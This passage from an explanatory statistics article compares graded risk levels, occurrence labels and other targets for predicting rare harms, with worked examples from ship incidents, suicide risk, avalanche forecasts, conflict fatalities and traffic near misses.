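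In the coastal example, with Harrell's factor-of-two prior and all 100,000 ships, the estimated odds ratio for severe incidents would be about 0.38, close to the true 0.33, because 400 severe incidents outweigh the prior. In a fleet of 5,000 with 20 severe incidents, it would be about 1.1. The model would estimate almost the same risk for coastal and ocean ships, when the risk actually differs by a factor of three. The fewer the severe incidents, the more the estimate depends on the prior.

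### Letting the data decide how much to borrow

Faletto and Bien doubt that proportional odds often holds exactly. People may test-drive an expensive car out of curiosity, for instance, so what predicts a test drive need not predict a purchase. Their method, PRESTO, gives every feature $j$ its own coefficient $\beta_{jk}$ at each cut-off $k$, then penalizes differences between neighbouring cut-offs. It minimizes

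$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \hat P(Y_i = y_i) \;+\; \lambda\left(\sum_{j}|\beta_{j1}| + \sum_{j}\sum_{k=2}^{K-1}|\beta_{jk}-\beta_{j,k-1}|\right)$$

The first part is the negative log-likelihood per record. The second part grows with the size of the coefficients at the lowest cut-off and the size of each change from one cut-off to the next. It uses absolute values, as the lasso does, so many of these terms become exactly zero. A feature can therefore have the same effect at two cut-offs and a different one at the third. When $\lambda$ is zero, the coefficients can differ freely between cut-offs. When $\lambda$ is large enough to remove all the differences, the model has proportional odds, and its shared coefficients are also shrunk.

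Faletto and Bien choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They also prove that PRESTO's coefficients approach the true ones as data accumulate, if only a few coefficients and differences are nonzero and the cut-offs never produce negative probabilities.

They tested PRESTO on simulated data with 2,500 records, ten features and four levels, and repeated each setting 700 times. The two lowest levels each held almost half of the records. From one cut-off to the next, each coefficient had a one-in-three chance, or in other runs a one-in-two chance, of moving up or down by 0.5. Proportional odds was therefore false throughout. The table gives the average squared error of the predicted risk of the top level, multiplied by 100,000:

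| Chance that a coefficient changes | Event fraction | Events per data set | Logistic regression | Proportional odds | PRESTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1.00% | 25 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.62% | 16 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.37% | 9 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.17% | 29 | 12.5 | 16.6 | 9.9 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.71% | 18 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.43% | 11 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

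PRESTO had the lowest average error in every row, and also in a harder test where every coefficient changed a little at every cut-off.

With 29 events and many coefficients that differed between cut-offs, proportional odds did worse than logistic regression, because the error from its false assumption outweighed the benefit of borrowing information from milder levels. With nine to eleven events, its error was less than half that of logistic regression, although its assumption was just as false. When events are that few, noise causes more error than a moderately wrong model. PRESTO's advantage over proportional odds had also nearly vanished at that point, since so few events give little information about which coefficients differ. Faletto and Bien suggest that when the final levels are very rare, it may be better to impose equal coefficients at the last few cut-offs.

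None of the methods predicted well with nine events. Under the simulation's settings, ignoring the features and predicting the average risk for every unit would have given an error of roughly 2.2 in the third row. Logistic regression did much worse than this baseline, and PRESTO's error was only about a third lower than the baseline's.

Minor events also add much more information in the simulated data than in the ship records. By Whitehead's formula, the four-level outcome in the third row carries roughly 70 times as much information as a label for the top level alone, compared with about ten times for the ships.

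The tests on real data are weaker evidence. One used 1,847 records of people tasting a soup and rating how sure they were that it was a familiar one. The event, being sure that the soup was familiar, happened in 12% of records. Faletto and Bien split the data at random 350 times, each time training on 90% and testing on the rest. The true risks are unknown, so they sorted the test records into ten groups by predicted risk and compared each prediction with the share of events in its group. The average squared error was 0.0096 for PRESTO, 0.0135 for proportional odds and 0.0157 for logistic regression.

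Each group held only about 18 records, so its share of events was very noisy. Predicting 12% for everyone would have scored about 0.006, better than all three methods. The measure rewards predictions close to the average and doesn't test whether the model separates high risks from low ones, so it favours a method that shrinks its coefficients.

The other data set covers 3,059 patients who all eventually developed diabetes. The levels were no diabetes, prediabetes and diabetes before a given age. Raising that age from 30 to 65 increased the event fraction from 0.9% to 51%. PRESTO had the lowest error at every age. At age 30, its error was 0.0009, compared with 0.0092 for proportional odds and 0.0096 for logistic regression.

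At age 65, however, the errors were 0.35 for PRESTO and 0.45 for the other two. Predicting 51% for everyone would have given an error of about 0.01 and could not have given one above 0.27. A logistic regression with five features and more than a thousand events should not do so badly, so something probably went wrong in the fitting or the scoring. Until someone identifies the problem, the simulations are the better evidence for PRESTO.

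## How are risk levels built, and have they beaten occurrence labels?

No clean test on real records of a rare harm has yet shown that a graded risk level predicts the harm better than an occurrence label. Most studies that use levels compare other things, such as two ways of selecting features or a model and a doctor. The levels also depend on choices that researchers seldom test, such as how many points an accident is worth or which diagnosis counts as severe.

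### Points for each ship incident

Chen and colleagues sort ship incidents into three categories. Category A covers deaths, total losses and other very serious consequences. Category B covers significant damage or a ship left unseaworthy, and Category C covers anything milder. On RightShip's advice, each A earns 6 points, each B 2 points and each C 1 point. If the letters stand for the number of incidents in the following year, a ship's total severity is

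$$6A + 2B + C$$

A total of 0 puts the ship at the low level, 1 or 2 at medium, and 3 or more at high.

The paper's worked example does not follow these weights. It scores a ship with three Category A incidents and one Category B incident as 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, but the formula gives 20. A total of 5 would be correct for three Category C incidents and one Category B incident, so "Category A" is probably a mistake for "Category C". Both totals put the ship at the high level.

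Because the high level starts at 3, the weight of 6 for Category A has no effect on the levels. Any weight of 3 or more would give every ship the same label. A ship reaches the high level if it has one A, two Bs, a B and a C, or three Cs. The weights of B and C do matter, and so does the cut at 3:

| Incidents in the year | Published scheme | 3 points for a B | High level starts at 4 | Worst incident only, A is high |
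|---|---|---|---|---|
| One C | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| One B | Medium | **High** | Medium | Medium |
| Three Cs | High | High | **Medium** | **Medium** |
| One B and one C | High | High | **Medium** | **Medium** |
| Two Bs | High | High | High | **Medium** |
| One A | High | High | High | High |

Under the published scheme, a ship with three scrapes ranks as higher risk than a ship left unseaworthy by a fire. An insurer who pays for every scrape might accept that ranking, but an inspector trying to prevent sinkings probably would not.

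Chen and colleagues do not break the levels down by incident category, so readers can't tell how many ships would change level under another scoring scheme. The number could be large. If one in ten of the 5,226 medium records had a single Category B incident, scoring a B as 3 points would move about 523 records into the high level, nearly doubling it from 534.

The yearly total is also not adjusted for how much a ship sails. A ship at sea all year has more chances to collect points than one laid up for months, so the level partly measures activity. Three of the 15 features the study selected are average sailing distances.

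### From ship levels to 15 features

Chen and colleagues resampled their data with SMOTE-Tomek, which applies SMOTE and then deletes records from pairs of mutual nearest neighbours with different labels. The resampled data had 9,500 low, 5,104 medium and 1,445 high records. At least 911 of the high records, or 63%, must be synthetic. Deleting neighbours cannot explain the loss of 116,392 low records, since each medium or high record can belong to only one such pair, so the procedure must have included another step that the paper does not describe.

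They trained a random forest on the resampled records and ranked the features by their SHAP values, which measure how far each feature moves the forest's predictions. Keeping only the top of this ranking, as a conventional method would, gave 14 features, eight of them physical measurements of the ship, such as its length and tonnage. To avoid such repetition, the researchers added a filter that compares each feature with the 14 ranked just below it and deletes any of those 14 whose correlation with it exceeds 0.2. They kept the first 15 remaining features because a forest with those 15 had the best cross-validated scores.

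Of the 15, three count deficiencies that port inspectors found, three measure sailing distance and three measure the ship's size. Two describe the flag state, two describe the managing company, and the last two record the ship's own detentions and incidents.

The list still contains near-duplicates. One feature sums the deficiencies of the past two years, and another sums them after multiplying the latest year's count by 5 and the previous year's by 4. If the two yearly counts have equal variance and are not negatively correlated, the correlation between these features is at least 0.99. Both could remain despite the threshold of 0.2 because the filter compares only features close together in the ranking.

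A poor record for the flag state pushed the forest's predictions towards both the low and the high level, and away from the medium one. A proportional odds model can't reproduce that pattern because it uses a single set of coefficients for all levels, so a feature that makes the high level more likely must also make the low level less likely. Chen and colleagues suggest that ships under poorly rated flags sail less and so have fewer incidents, but that many still have severe ones. Under-reporting of minor incidents would produce the same pattern.

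The scores that guided the selection are hard to trust. The researchers resampled before cross-validating, so a test record could have synthetic near-copies in the training data. The resampled data also had a very different mix of levels from the fleet's. Always predicting "low" is right for 59% of the resampled records and 96% of the original ones. If half of a model's "high" predictions are right in the resampled data, only 3% to 27% would be right in the original data, depending on whether the false alarms are mostly low or mostly medium records.

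The four overlapping snapshots of the fleet cause a similar problem. If one incident turns two of a ship's records into events, a random five-fold split puts those records in different folds 80% of the time. The forest can then identify the ship from its length, draught and tonnage. This may partly explain why physical measurements dominated the conventional ranking, which Chen and colleagues found counterintuitive. They describe ordinary five-fold cross-validation and do not mention keeping a ship's records in the same fold.

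The comparison also gave the new method an advantage. Chen and colleagues tried 35 combinations of correlation threshold and window length, chose the one with the best cross-validated scores, and then compared those same scores with the conventional method's. The conventional method had only the length of its list to tune. They call the resulting performance "relatively low" in one passage and "satisfactory" in another.

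The inspection deficiencies may well still be useful predictors. But the researchers trained every model on the graded levels, so their experiment provides no evidence that the levels work better than an occurrence label.

Four of the five researchers fixed part of the testing in a follow-up, *A big data-driven meta classifier for cross-sectional classification of vessel incident risk* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by validating their models on 2022 data kept out of the training sample. They report better precision and ranking than earlier models and a method used in the industry. They compared classifiers and did not test the choice of label.

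### Diagnosis codes and suicide

Levels can also come from hospital records. *Stabilized Sparse Ordinal Regression for Medical Risk Stratification* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2014) studied 7,578 mental health patients whose suicide risk had been assessed 17,566 times by staff at Barwon Health, a hospital service in Victoria, Australia. A senior psychiatrist helped the researchers assign levels to diagnosis codes. For example, an open wound of the forearm counts as moderate and an open wound of the neck as high. The worst code in the period after an assessment sets the outcome, so several minor episodes never add up to the high level, although they can for ships.

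Within three months, a moderate outcome followed 1,436 assessments and a high one followed 858. The 858 include 41 assessments that were followed by suicide.

Tran and colleagues fitted three graded models, using a lasso penalty to select from 5,376 features in the hospital records. One was a proportional odds model. The other two were stagewise models, which first estimate the chance that a patient stays at the low level and then, for patients who pass it, the chance that they stop at moderate. One stagewise model used the same coefficients for both steps, and the other used separate ones. In cross-validation, they kept all of a patient's assessments on the same side of each split.

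They compared the models with the staff's own ratings. The counts below come from their results, and I have added the average result of choosing assessments at random:

| Method | Rated moderate or high | Moderate or high outcomes among them (of 2,294) | Suicides among them (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 3,444 | 764 | 14 |
| Proportional odds | 3,821 | 985 | 30 |
| Stagewise, shared coefficients | 3,920 | 1,156 | 29 |
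| Stagewise, separate coefficients | 3,973 | 1,186 | 29 |
| Random choice | 3,821 | 499 | 9 |

The models caught about twice as many suicides as the clinicians while rating 11% to 15% more assessments as moderate or high. Even with only 41 suicides, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for the share of suicides caught is about 58% to 84% for the proportional odds model and 22% to 49% for the clinicians. Most alarms were still false, as with any rare event. The proportional odds model raised 127 alarms for each suicide it caught, and the clinicians raised 246.

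(The paper's table also claims that the models cut the number of missed cases by 30% to 40%. Its own counts give 14% to 28%.)

The comparison puts the clinicians at a disadvantage. A clinician who rates a patient as high-risk will often arrange closer care, and if that care prevents an attempt, the rating counts as a false alarm. The researchers also chose the strength of the lasso penalty from cross-validated results, which slightly favours the models. But models trained only on the items in the staff's own assessments also beat the staff's overall ratings, so part of the gain came from combining the same information better. On the F-score, which combines precision and sensitivity, those models scored 20% to 22% for the high level at three months, compared with 10% for the clinicians and 28% to 29% for models trained on hospital records.

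None of this shows whether grading helped, because Tran and colleagues report no model trained on suicide alone or on any other occurrence label. They had set out to predict suicide itself, but they write that this goal "was quickly deemed impossible", partly because they thought it would take detailed data on millions of patients.

Whitehead's formula suggests that the important comparison would be between the three levels and a label that is yes for any moderate or high outcome. If a feature affects the odds equally at every cut-off, the three levels carry only 0.5% more information than that label, though they carry about 49 times as much as a label for suicide alone and 2.5 times as much as a label for the high level. An any-event label might therefore have caught nearly as many of the 41 suicides. The separate stagewise coefficients give some reason to doubt that the effects are equal,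 though. Emergency visits led the list of features for the moderate level, while recent drug poisoning and earlier high-lethality attempts led the list for the high level.

The paper's stability results have the same limitation. The researchers drew 30 random halves of the training data in each of ten folds, which gave 300 models, and recorded how often each feature kept a nonzero coefficient. The average selection rate fell as they went further down the ranking. They then added a penalty that pulls the coefficients of related features together:

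$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j,k} W_{jk}(w_j - w_k)^2$$

Here $w_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$, and $W_{jk}$ is positive if the two features are related, for example if they record the same diagnosis in different periods or belong to the same branch of the diagnosis codes. The penalty made selection more stable for every type of model and hardly changed the predictions. All 300 models trained on the same graded outcome, so the gain in stability came from the information about which features are related. The study contains no evidence that grading the label makes selection more stable.

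### Avalanche danger levels

Swiss avalanche forecasters publish a danger level from 1 (low) to 5 (very high). The level sums up how unstable the snow is, how widespread the unstable spots are and how large the avalanches could be. Nobody can measure it directly, so the label records an expert's judgement.

Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven automated predictions of the avalanche danger level for dry-snow conditions*, trained two random forests on weather measurements and simulated snow layers. One learned from about 230,000 danger levels published over 21 winters, and the other from about a tenth as many, which the researchers had checked against other evidence, such as reports from trained field observers. They merged level 5 with level 4 because forecasters used level 5 less than 0.1% of the time. They tested both forests on the next two winters.

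The first forest matched the checked levels from those winters 76% of the time, and the second 78%. The first forest's level was too high in 17% of cases and too low in 7%, while the second's was too high in 12% and too low in 10%. Swiss forecasters are known to err on the high side, and the first forest learned the same tendency from their published levels. On days when fewer than 60% of observers agreed with the published forecast, that forecast was probably wrong in many places, but the first forest still matched it more often than the second did.

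Another experiment shows how easily a model can score well by copying a habit. The researchers gave the first forest an extra feature, the level published the day before:

| Published level since the day before | Share of cases | Accuracy without the previous level | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 10% | 67% | 43% |
| Unchanged | 76% | 77% | 97% |
| Lowered | 14% | 59% | 29% |
| All | 100% | 74% | 82% |

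Overall accuracy rose by eight points, but the forest got much worse on days when the danger changed, which is when people most need a new forecast. Repeating the previous day's level would have matched 76% of the published levels, slightly more than the forest did without the extra feature.

The researchers also removed level 4 cases with less than 30 centimetres of new snow in three days from the labels, because they considered such cases unlikely. New snow is among the strongest features, so removing these cases made level 4 easier to predict from new snow than it would be in practice.

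The Swiss Data Science Center's later system, *RAvaFcast*, takes the forest's predictions at weather stations, spreads them across the map and produces a level for each warning region, in line with the official bulletins. Swiss forecasters first included the danger-level model in their discussions in the winter of 2023/24, according to the German science news service idw. Levels published since then may partly reflect the model's output. A new model trained on them would then learn from the earlier model as well as the forecasters, and its agreement with the published levels would be weaker evidence that it is right.

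### Labels for what could have happened

The severity of an incident depends partly on luck. Suppose a 10-kilogram pipe falls 16 metres and lands beside a worker without injuring anyone. Its impact energy is about 1,570 joules, just above the 1,500-joule threshold that Bayona and colleagues use for high-energy hazards. An any-event label might count this as an incident, but a severity score based on injuries would be zero. A potential-severity label would mark the report as serious because the pipe could have killed someone.

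Such labels depend on judgement even more than diagnosis codes do. Most experts would agree about the pipe, but they might disagree about a worker with a migraine who makes a harmless mistake, because they have to imagine which other mistakes the worker could have made.

Few companies can afford to have experts read every report, so most reports have no label, and treating these as "no" distorts the model. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 reports describe an incident that could have killed someone, and experts have read a random 10,000 and marked 100. If an analyst labels every unread report "no", the other 900 are counted as harmless, and the model's predicted risks will be about a tenth of the true ones. The model can still rank the reports correctly, because the experts read a random sample. If they had mostly read reports with injuries, the model would tend to rank injuries high and miss incidents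 that could have killed someone but hurt no one, such as a falling pipe.

An analyst can create more labels with rules, for instance by marking every report that mentions a fire. A model trained on these labels may mostly learn the rules, especially if its features include the fields the rules use. Testing it on labels made by the same rules would not reveal this.

Potential-severity labels also measure something different from the ship labels. A model that classifies incident reports estimates how bad a past incident could have been, not whether a site will have a death next year. To test whether the labels help with forecasting, an analyst would have to count the incidents labeled potentially severe at each site and check whether that count predicts later deaths better than a count of all incidents does.

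### Direct tests of the two kinds of label

Very few published tests train models on both risk levels and occurrence labels and score them on the same event. The clearest are Faletto and Bien's simulations, in which the graded models did better. However, those simulations never included a model trained on an "any event" label.

Some papers that appear to compare the two kinds of label score them with different metrics. *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning* (2026) trained models on hospital data from 2022 and 2023 and tested them on data from 2024. It used AUC to score a yes-or-no model of whether a patient improved, and weighted kappa to score the graded model. Weighted kappa measures agreement between predicted and actual levels and penalizes large errors more than small ones. AUC and kappa are on different scales, so the two scores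 can't be compared to tell which label worked better. The paper could have made a direct comparison by also calculating an AUC for "improved" from the graded model's probabilities.

*Using ordinal outcomes to construct and select biomarker combinations for single-level prediction* (2018) examines whether grading patients' disease as absent, mild or severe can improve predictions of severe disease alone. It treats building biomarker combinations and choosing among existing ones as separate uses of the grading. *The leap to ordinal* (2022), on recovery from brain injury, warns that features which predict a yes-or-no outcome well may be unable to tell neighbouring levels apart. *Ordinal Encoding as a Regularizer in Binary Loss for Solar Flare Prediction* (2025) adds the order of the classes to the training objective of a yes-or-no model. This design allows a fair test of whether the ordering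 helps, because the model can be trained with and without it while predicting the same event.

*Salvaging Forbidden Treasure in Medical Data* (2025) does score its models on the same rare event, but the extra information comes from surrogate outcomes instead of severity levels. In the smaller of its two samples, an ordinary regression for the event had an average AUC of 0.666, and one that also learned from the surrogates had 0.692. With ten times as much data, the AUCs were 0.736 and 0.741. For neural networks, learning from the surrogates raised the AUC by 0.008 in the smaller sample and 0.077 in the larger one. Surrogates can therefore help, but how much depends on the algorithm as well as the amount of data.

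The closest thing to a direct test on a real hazard comes from the Swiss avalanche service. In *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?*, Techel, Purves and colleagues (2025) scored several forecasts on avalanches that observers had reported over three winters. These included the official forecasts, the random forest trained on checked danger levels, and a natural-avalanche model trained on whether an avalanche had released by itself near a weather station. For the random forest, they used the probability of level 3 or higher as its score.

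People seldom record that a slope did not slide, so the researchers compared the avalanches with 709 reference points spread across the Swiss Alps. They grouped each model's predictions into steps with the same frequencies as the official forecast's levels and sub-levels. For each step, they divided the number of avalanches by the number of reference conditions. The better a forecast separates dangerous conditions from safe ones, the faster this ratio rises from step to step.

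For natural avalanches, the ratio rose by an average factor of 2.07 per step for the model trained on avalanches and 2.0 for the model trained on danger levels. But the danger-level model had the largest rise of any model from the lowest step to the highest, a factor of 1,163. The official forecasts rose by a factor of 2.20 to 2.26 per step and 1,206 to 1,274 overall, but the forecasters could see the models' output and field reports when writing the forecasts.

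An occurrence label and a graded label produced forecasts of about equal quality, which is some evidence that expert levels contain information about avalanches. It is only weak evidence about how the labels themselves compare, because the models and the test data also differed. The natural-avalanche model combined simple regressions on new snow with the output of a third model, which estimates how unstable the snow is, while the danger-level model was a random forest with many features. The natural-avalanche model also had no forecasts for the first winter, so the researchers scored it on 1,960 avalanches and the danger-level model on 2,547.

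Techel and colleagues also scored the danger-level model on human-triggered avalanches, which, unlike natural ones, depend on the forecast itself. At level 4, fewer people go into the mountains, so they trigger fewer avalanches, and the ratio for the official forecasts fell at the top step.

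## Which other targets can replace yes or no?

Besides a graded risk level, analysts can predict the measurement behind the event, the number of deaths, the time until the event, or how close a unit came to disaster. These targets use information that an occurrence label discards, but estimating the chance of the rare event from them requires extra assumptions.

### Predicting the measurement behind the event

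A river floods a town when its level passes the top of the bank. An analyst can model the level with linear regression, using the levels recorded in every year, and then calculate the chance that the river will pass the top of the bank. Sorting the years into "flood" and "no flood" first would lose most of the information, as splitting a measurement into two categories usually does when the event is rare.

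Suppose the river's yearly peak has averaged 4.0 metres over 40 years of records, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and has never reached the top of the 5.5-metre bank. A logistic regression would have no floods to learn from. But the top of the bank is three standard deviations above the average, so if the peaks follow a normal distribution, the chance of a flood is 0.135% a year, or about once in 740 years.

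Features affect the predicted risk by changing the expected peak. If a snowy winter raises the expected peak by 0.25 metres and leaves the spread unchanged, the bank is only 2.5 standard deviations above it, and the flood risk rises to 0.62%, 4.6 times its previous level. All 40 peaks help to estimate the effect of snow, although none of them was a flood.

The weakness is the assumed shape of the tail. The table compares the normal distribution with one that has the same average and standard deviation but heavier tails (a t distribution with four degrees of freedom):

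| Height of the bank | Yearly flood risk, normal | Yearly flood risk, heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 m | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 5.5 m | 0.135% | 0.66% |
| 6.0 m | 0.003% | 0.24% |

The two distributions agree on the chance that water will top a 5-metre bank, but differ by a factor of 76 for a 6-metre bank. Forty years of high-water records can't show which distribution is right, because both imply about one peak above 5.0 metres in that time and usually none above 5.5.

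A feature can also change the spread of outcomes without changing the average. Suppose clearing a forest leaves the average peak at 4.0 metres but raises the standard deviation to 0.6. The flood risk rises from 0.135% to 0.62%, but a linear regression would show no effect from clearing. And for many rare harms, nobody records a measurement that has a known threshold.

### Counting deaths instead of wars

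VIEWS, a conflict early-warning system run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), has published monthly forecasts for Africa since July 2018. At first it forecast the probability of conflict. The team's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) explains the switch to forecasting the number of deaths. An alert threshold of 500 deaths a month leaves few cases to learn from and draws attention away from smaller conflicts. A threshold of 25 a year provides many cases, but gives minor clashes the same alert as the Syrian civil war. Anyone choosing between an any-event and a severe-event label for ships faces the same trade-off.

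Numbers of deaths are hard to model because most of them are zero and a few are enormous. A common solution is a two-part model, also called a hurdle model, which separates whether anything happens from how much:

$$P(Y > c) = P(Y > 0) \times P(Y > c \mid Y > 0)$$

A classifier trained on all records gives the first factor, and a model trained only on the records with deaths gives the second. The death counts therefore help only with the second factor, and the first still has all the difficulties of an any-event label.

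In the VIEWS data, the second factor has to cover a wide range of death counts. From 1990 to 2020, 8,700 country-months (one country in one month) had deaths in fighting that involved a government, and 87.5% of country-months had none. The median of the 8,700 was 28 deaths, but the mean was 173. If the logarithm of the deaths is normally distributed, the median and mean determine the whole distribution, which implies 81 country-months with more than 2,500 deaths and 9 with more than 10,000. The actual numbers were 87 and 11.

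The fit is good but partly circular, because the deadliest months raise the mean that determines the curve. Some of those monthly totals are also artefacts of how deaths were recorded. ViEWS notes that its figure of more than 48,000 deaths in Ethiopia in June 2000 covers the whole first half of that year.

In 2020 VIEWS held a competition to predict changes in deaths, and most entries did worse than a forecast of no change. A few did better, so the organisers still concluded, in PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, that complex models are perhaps the best individual tools available.

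The next challenge asked for a probability distribution over the number of deaths. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, justify this with two forecasts that have the same average. One gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. The other gives a 40% chance of none and a 60% chance of two. Both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first warns of a massacre. (The paper prints one death instead of two, which would make the second average 0.6.)

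Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, along with forecasts for 2018 to 2023, for which the outcomes were already known. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. For counts, it is the sum of the Brier scores for every yes-or-no question of the form "more than $x$ deaths?" A secondary log score is lower when a forecast gave more probability to the range containing the actual number of deaths.

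Hegre and colleagues also published scores for some deliberately simple forecasts. The table adds a transformer, a type of neural network, from Macis, Tagliapietra and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Fatalities with Pre-trained Temporal Transformers*. The scores are averages over countries for 2018 to 2023:

| Forecast | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 1.59 |
| Last known month continues | 158.2 | 1.14 |
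| Random draws from 20 years of world history | 56.2 | 1.14 |
| The country's own past 12 months ("Conflictology") | 49.4 | 0.65 |
| Transformer | 48.9 | 0.96 |

Conflictology treats the death counts of the past 12 months as 12 equally likely outcomes. The transformer's CRPS was 1% better than Conflictology's overall but worse in four of the six years, and its log score was clearly worse. Macis and colleagues give Conflictology's average CRPS as 49.03, but their own yearly figures average 49.36. They did not tune the transformer, so a tuned one might do better.

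The second level of the challenge divided Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares, each about 55 kilometres wide at the equator. Fewer than 0.4% of squares have any deaths in an average month. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) built a two-part model for these squares. A random forest or XGBoost estimates the chance of any deaths, and another tree-based model, trained only on squares with deaths, estimates how many. If the chance is 3%, 30 of the forecast's 1,000 draws come from the second model and the other 970 are zero.

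Mittermaier and colleagues' model for the whole area had a lower CRPS than the best simple forecast in all six test years. The improvement was 4% to 10% in four of them but only 0.3% to 0.4% in 2021 and 2022, which were very deadly years. A forecast of zero everywhere has a CRPS equal to the average number of deaths per square, and 2021 and 2022 account for 77% of its six-year total. A few extreme months that no model foresaw therefore dominate the score and obscure any skill elsewhere. Based on simulations, Mittermaier and colleagues concluded that the small differences in their scores probably reflect sizable differences in forecast quality.

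Forecasting the real future is the fairest test. In February 2025, more than halfway through the forecast period, PRIO reported that Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and squares. Mittermaier and colleagues now report that their models ranked first among all contributions for the squares. If "contributions" means only the teams' entries, we can't tell whether their models overtook Conflictology.

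Complex models have therefore sometimes beaten simple baselines, but narrowly, and the result depends on which score is used. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports a similar result for yes-or-no forecasts. A neural network and the older VIEWS models both did much better than a no-change forecast on most measures, but the no-change forecast stayed competitive on the Brier score.

Persistence also makes the most quoted forecasts look more skillful than they are. According to ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024. Wars often last for years, so the fair comparison is with how many of the 2024 ten were also among the previous year's ten deadliest.

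### Time until the event

A model can also predict *when* a unit has the event. Survival analysis does this by modeling the hazard, the rate of events among units that have not yet had one. Features multiply the hazard, much as they multiply the odds in logistic regression.

Recording when an event happened, as well as whether it did, adds almost no information when few units have the event. Suppose ordinary ships have a 4.4% chance of an incident in a year and neglected ships have twice the hazard. Among ships that have an incident during the year, the average date is close to the end of June in both groups, and only about 1.4 days earlier for the neglected ships. Whether an incident happened in March or October is therefore very little help in telling which kind of ship it was.

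The gain has a simple formula if a feature has a small effect, multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout, and the analyst follows every unit for the whole period. Let $p$ be the event fraction and $\Lambda = -\log(1-p)$. Then

$$\frac{\text{information with times}}{\text{information without}} = \left(\frac{\sinh(\Lambda/2)}{\Lambda/2}\right)^2 \approx 1 + \frac{\Lambda^2}{12}$$

| Event fraction | Extra information from the times |
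|---|---|
| 4.4% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 53% |

For the ship records, the times would add about as little as the split between medium and high levels did. Only a longer follow-up or more ships would add much.

Survival analysis can also use incomplete records. If an owner scraps a ship in May after five months without an incident, an analyst using yearly occurrence labels must either drop the record or label it "no incident", which treats five safe months as twelve. A survival model includes only the five months. It can also follow each ship through its whole history, so each incident counts once, whereas the overlapping one-year labels in Chen and colleagues' data can count the same incident more than once.

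The main weakness is that the usual methods assume ships that leave the data early had the same risk as similar ships that stayed. If owners scrap ships because they have become dangerous, and the features don't capture that danger, the model will underestimate the risk of old ships.

### How close did it come?

Traffic researchers can study many near misses. When two cars cross the same spot at a junction, the post-encroachment time is the gap between the first car leaving the spot and the second arriving. A gap of three seconds is routine, half a second is alarming, and zero is a crash. A camera can record thousands of these gaps before a crash occurs, and there may never be one.

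To get from gaps to crashes, researchers use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample. Its central result for this purpose is that, for a very wide range of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold follow approximately the same family of curves:

$$P(\text{excess} > x) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-x/\sigma}$. The analyst estimates the tail's shape from the closest calls instead of assuming a normal tail, as in the river example.

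Suppose a camera records 200 gaps shorter than one second in a week. Let the excess be how far a gap falls below one second, so a crash is an excess of 1, and let $\sigma$ be 0.1 seconds. The forecast depends on $\xi$:

| Shape $\xi$ | Chance that such a gap is a crash | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1 in 1,050,000 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 3,300 | 3.1 |

With 200 gaps from a week of video, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.07, which is too large to distinguish a junction with three crashes a year from one with a crash every century. Fifty weeks of video would reduce the standard error to 0.01.

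Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, checked such estimates against crash records. They used post-encroachment times to estimate the number of right-angle crashes at junctions with traffic lights. The estimates showed a promising relationship with recorded crashes but were imprecise.

More video would make such estimates more precise, but it would not correct for a difference in causes between short gaps and crashes. If most short gaps involve drivers who saw each other and judged the gap safe, while many crashes involve a driver who never saw the other, then extrapolating from closer and closer passes won't show how often crashes happen. This is a version of the problem with learning about severe events from minor ones.

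Developers of automated vehicles want to know the chance of a crash at each moment, given where everything is and how fast it is moving. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, call this chance "criticality" and work with data in which non-events outnumber events by more than 10,000 to one. If a model catches 80% of events and raises a false alarm for only 0.1% of non-events, then at 10,000 to one about 7% of its alarms are correct.

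The method trains in three stages. First, a model learns to score events above non-events, and moments with clearly low scores are assigned a criticality of zero and removed. A neural network then learns to classify the harder moments that remain. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the final part of that network, using only the runs that ended in a crash.

Bai and colleagues were motivated by automated vehicles but tested their method on two standard computer simulations, a lunar lander and a walking robot. They report higher precision and sensitivity than earlier methods. They evaluate it with ROC and precision-recall curves, which test the ranking but not the probabilities. The probabilities need a separate test because dropping whole runs that did not end in a crash raises the apparent risk, as undersampling does. Dropping moments because their features look safe leaves the risk of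 the remaining moments unchanged. Researchers can also generate as many crashes as they want in a simulator, which they can't do with road data.

### Getting back to a probability

Whichever target a model learns, someone usually has to use its forecast to make a yes-or-no decision. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working with VIEWS on a scheme to release money before conflict causes a food crisis, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026). Such a scheme might pay out when the chance of more than 500 deaths in a month passes 20%.

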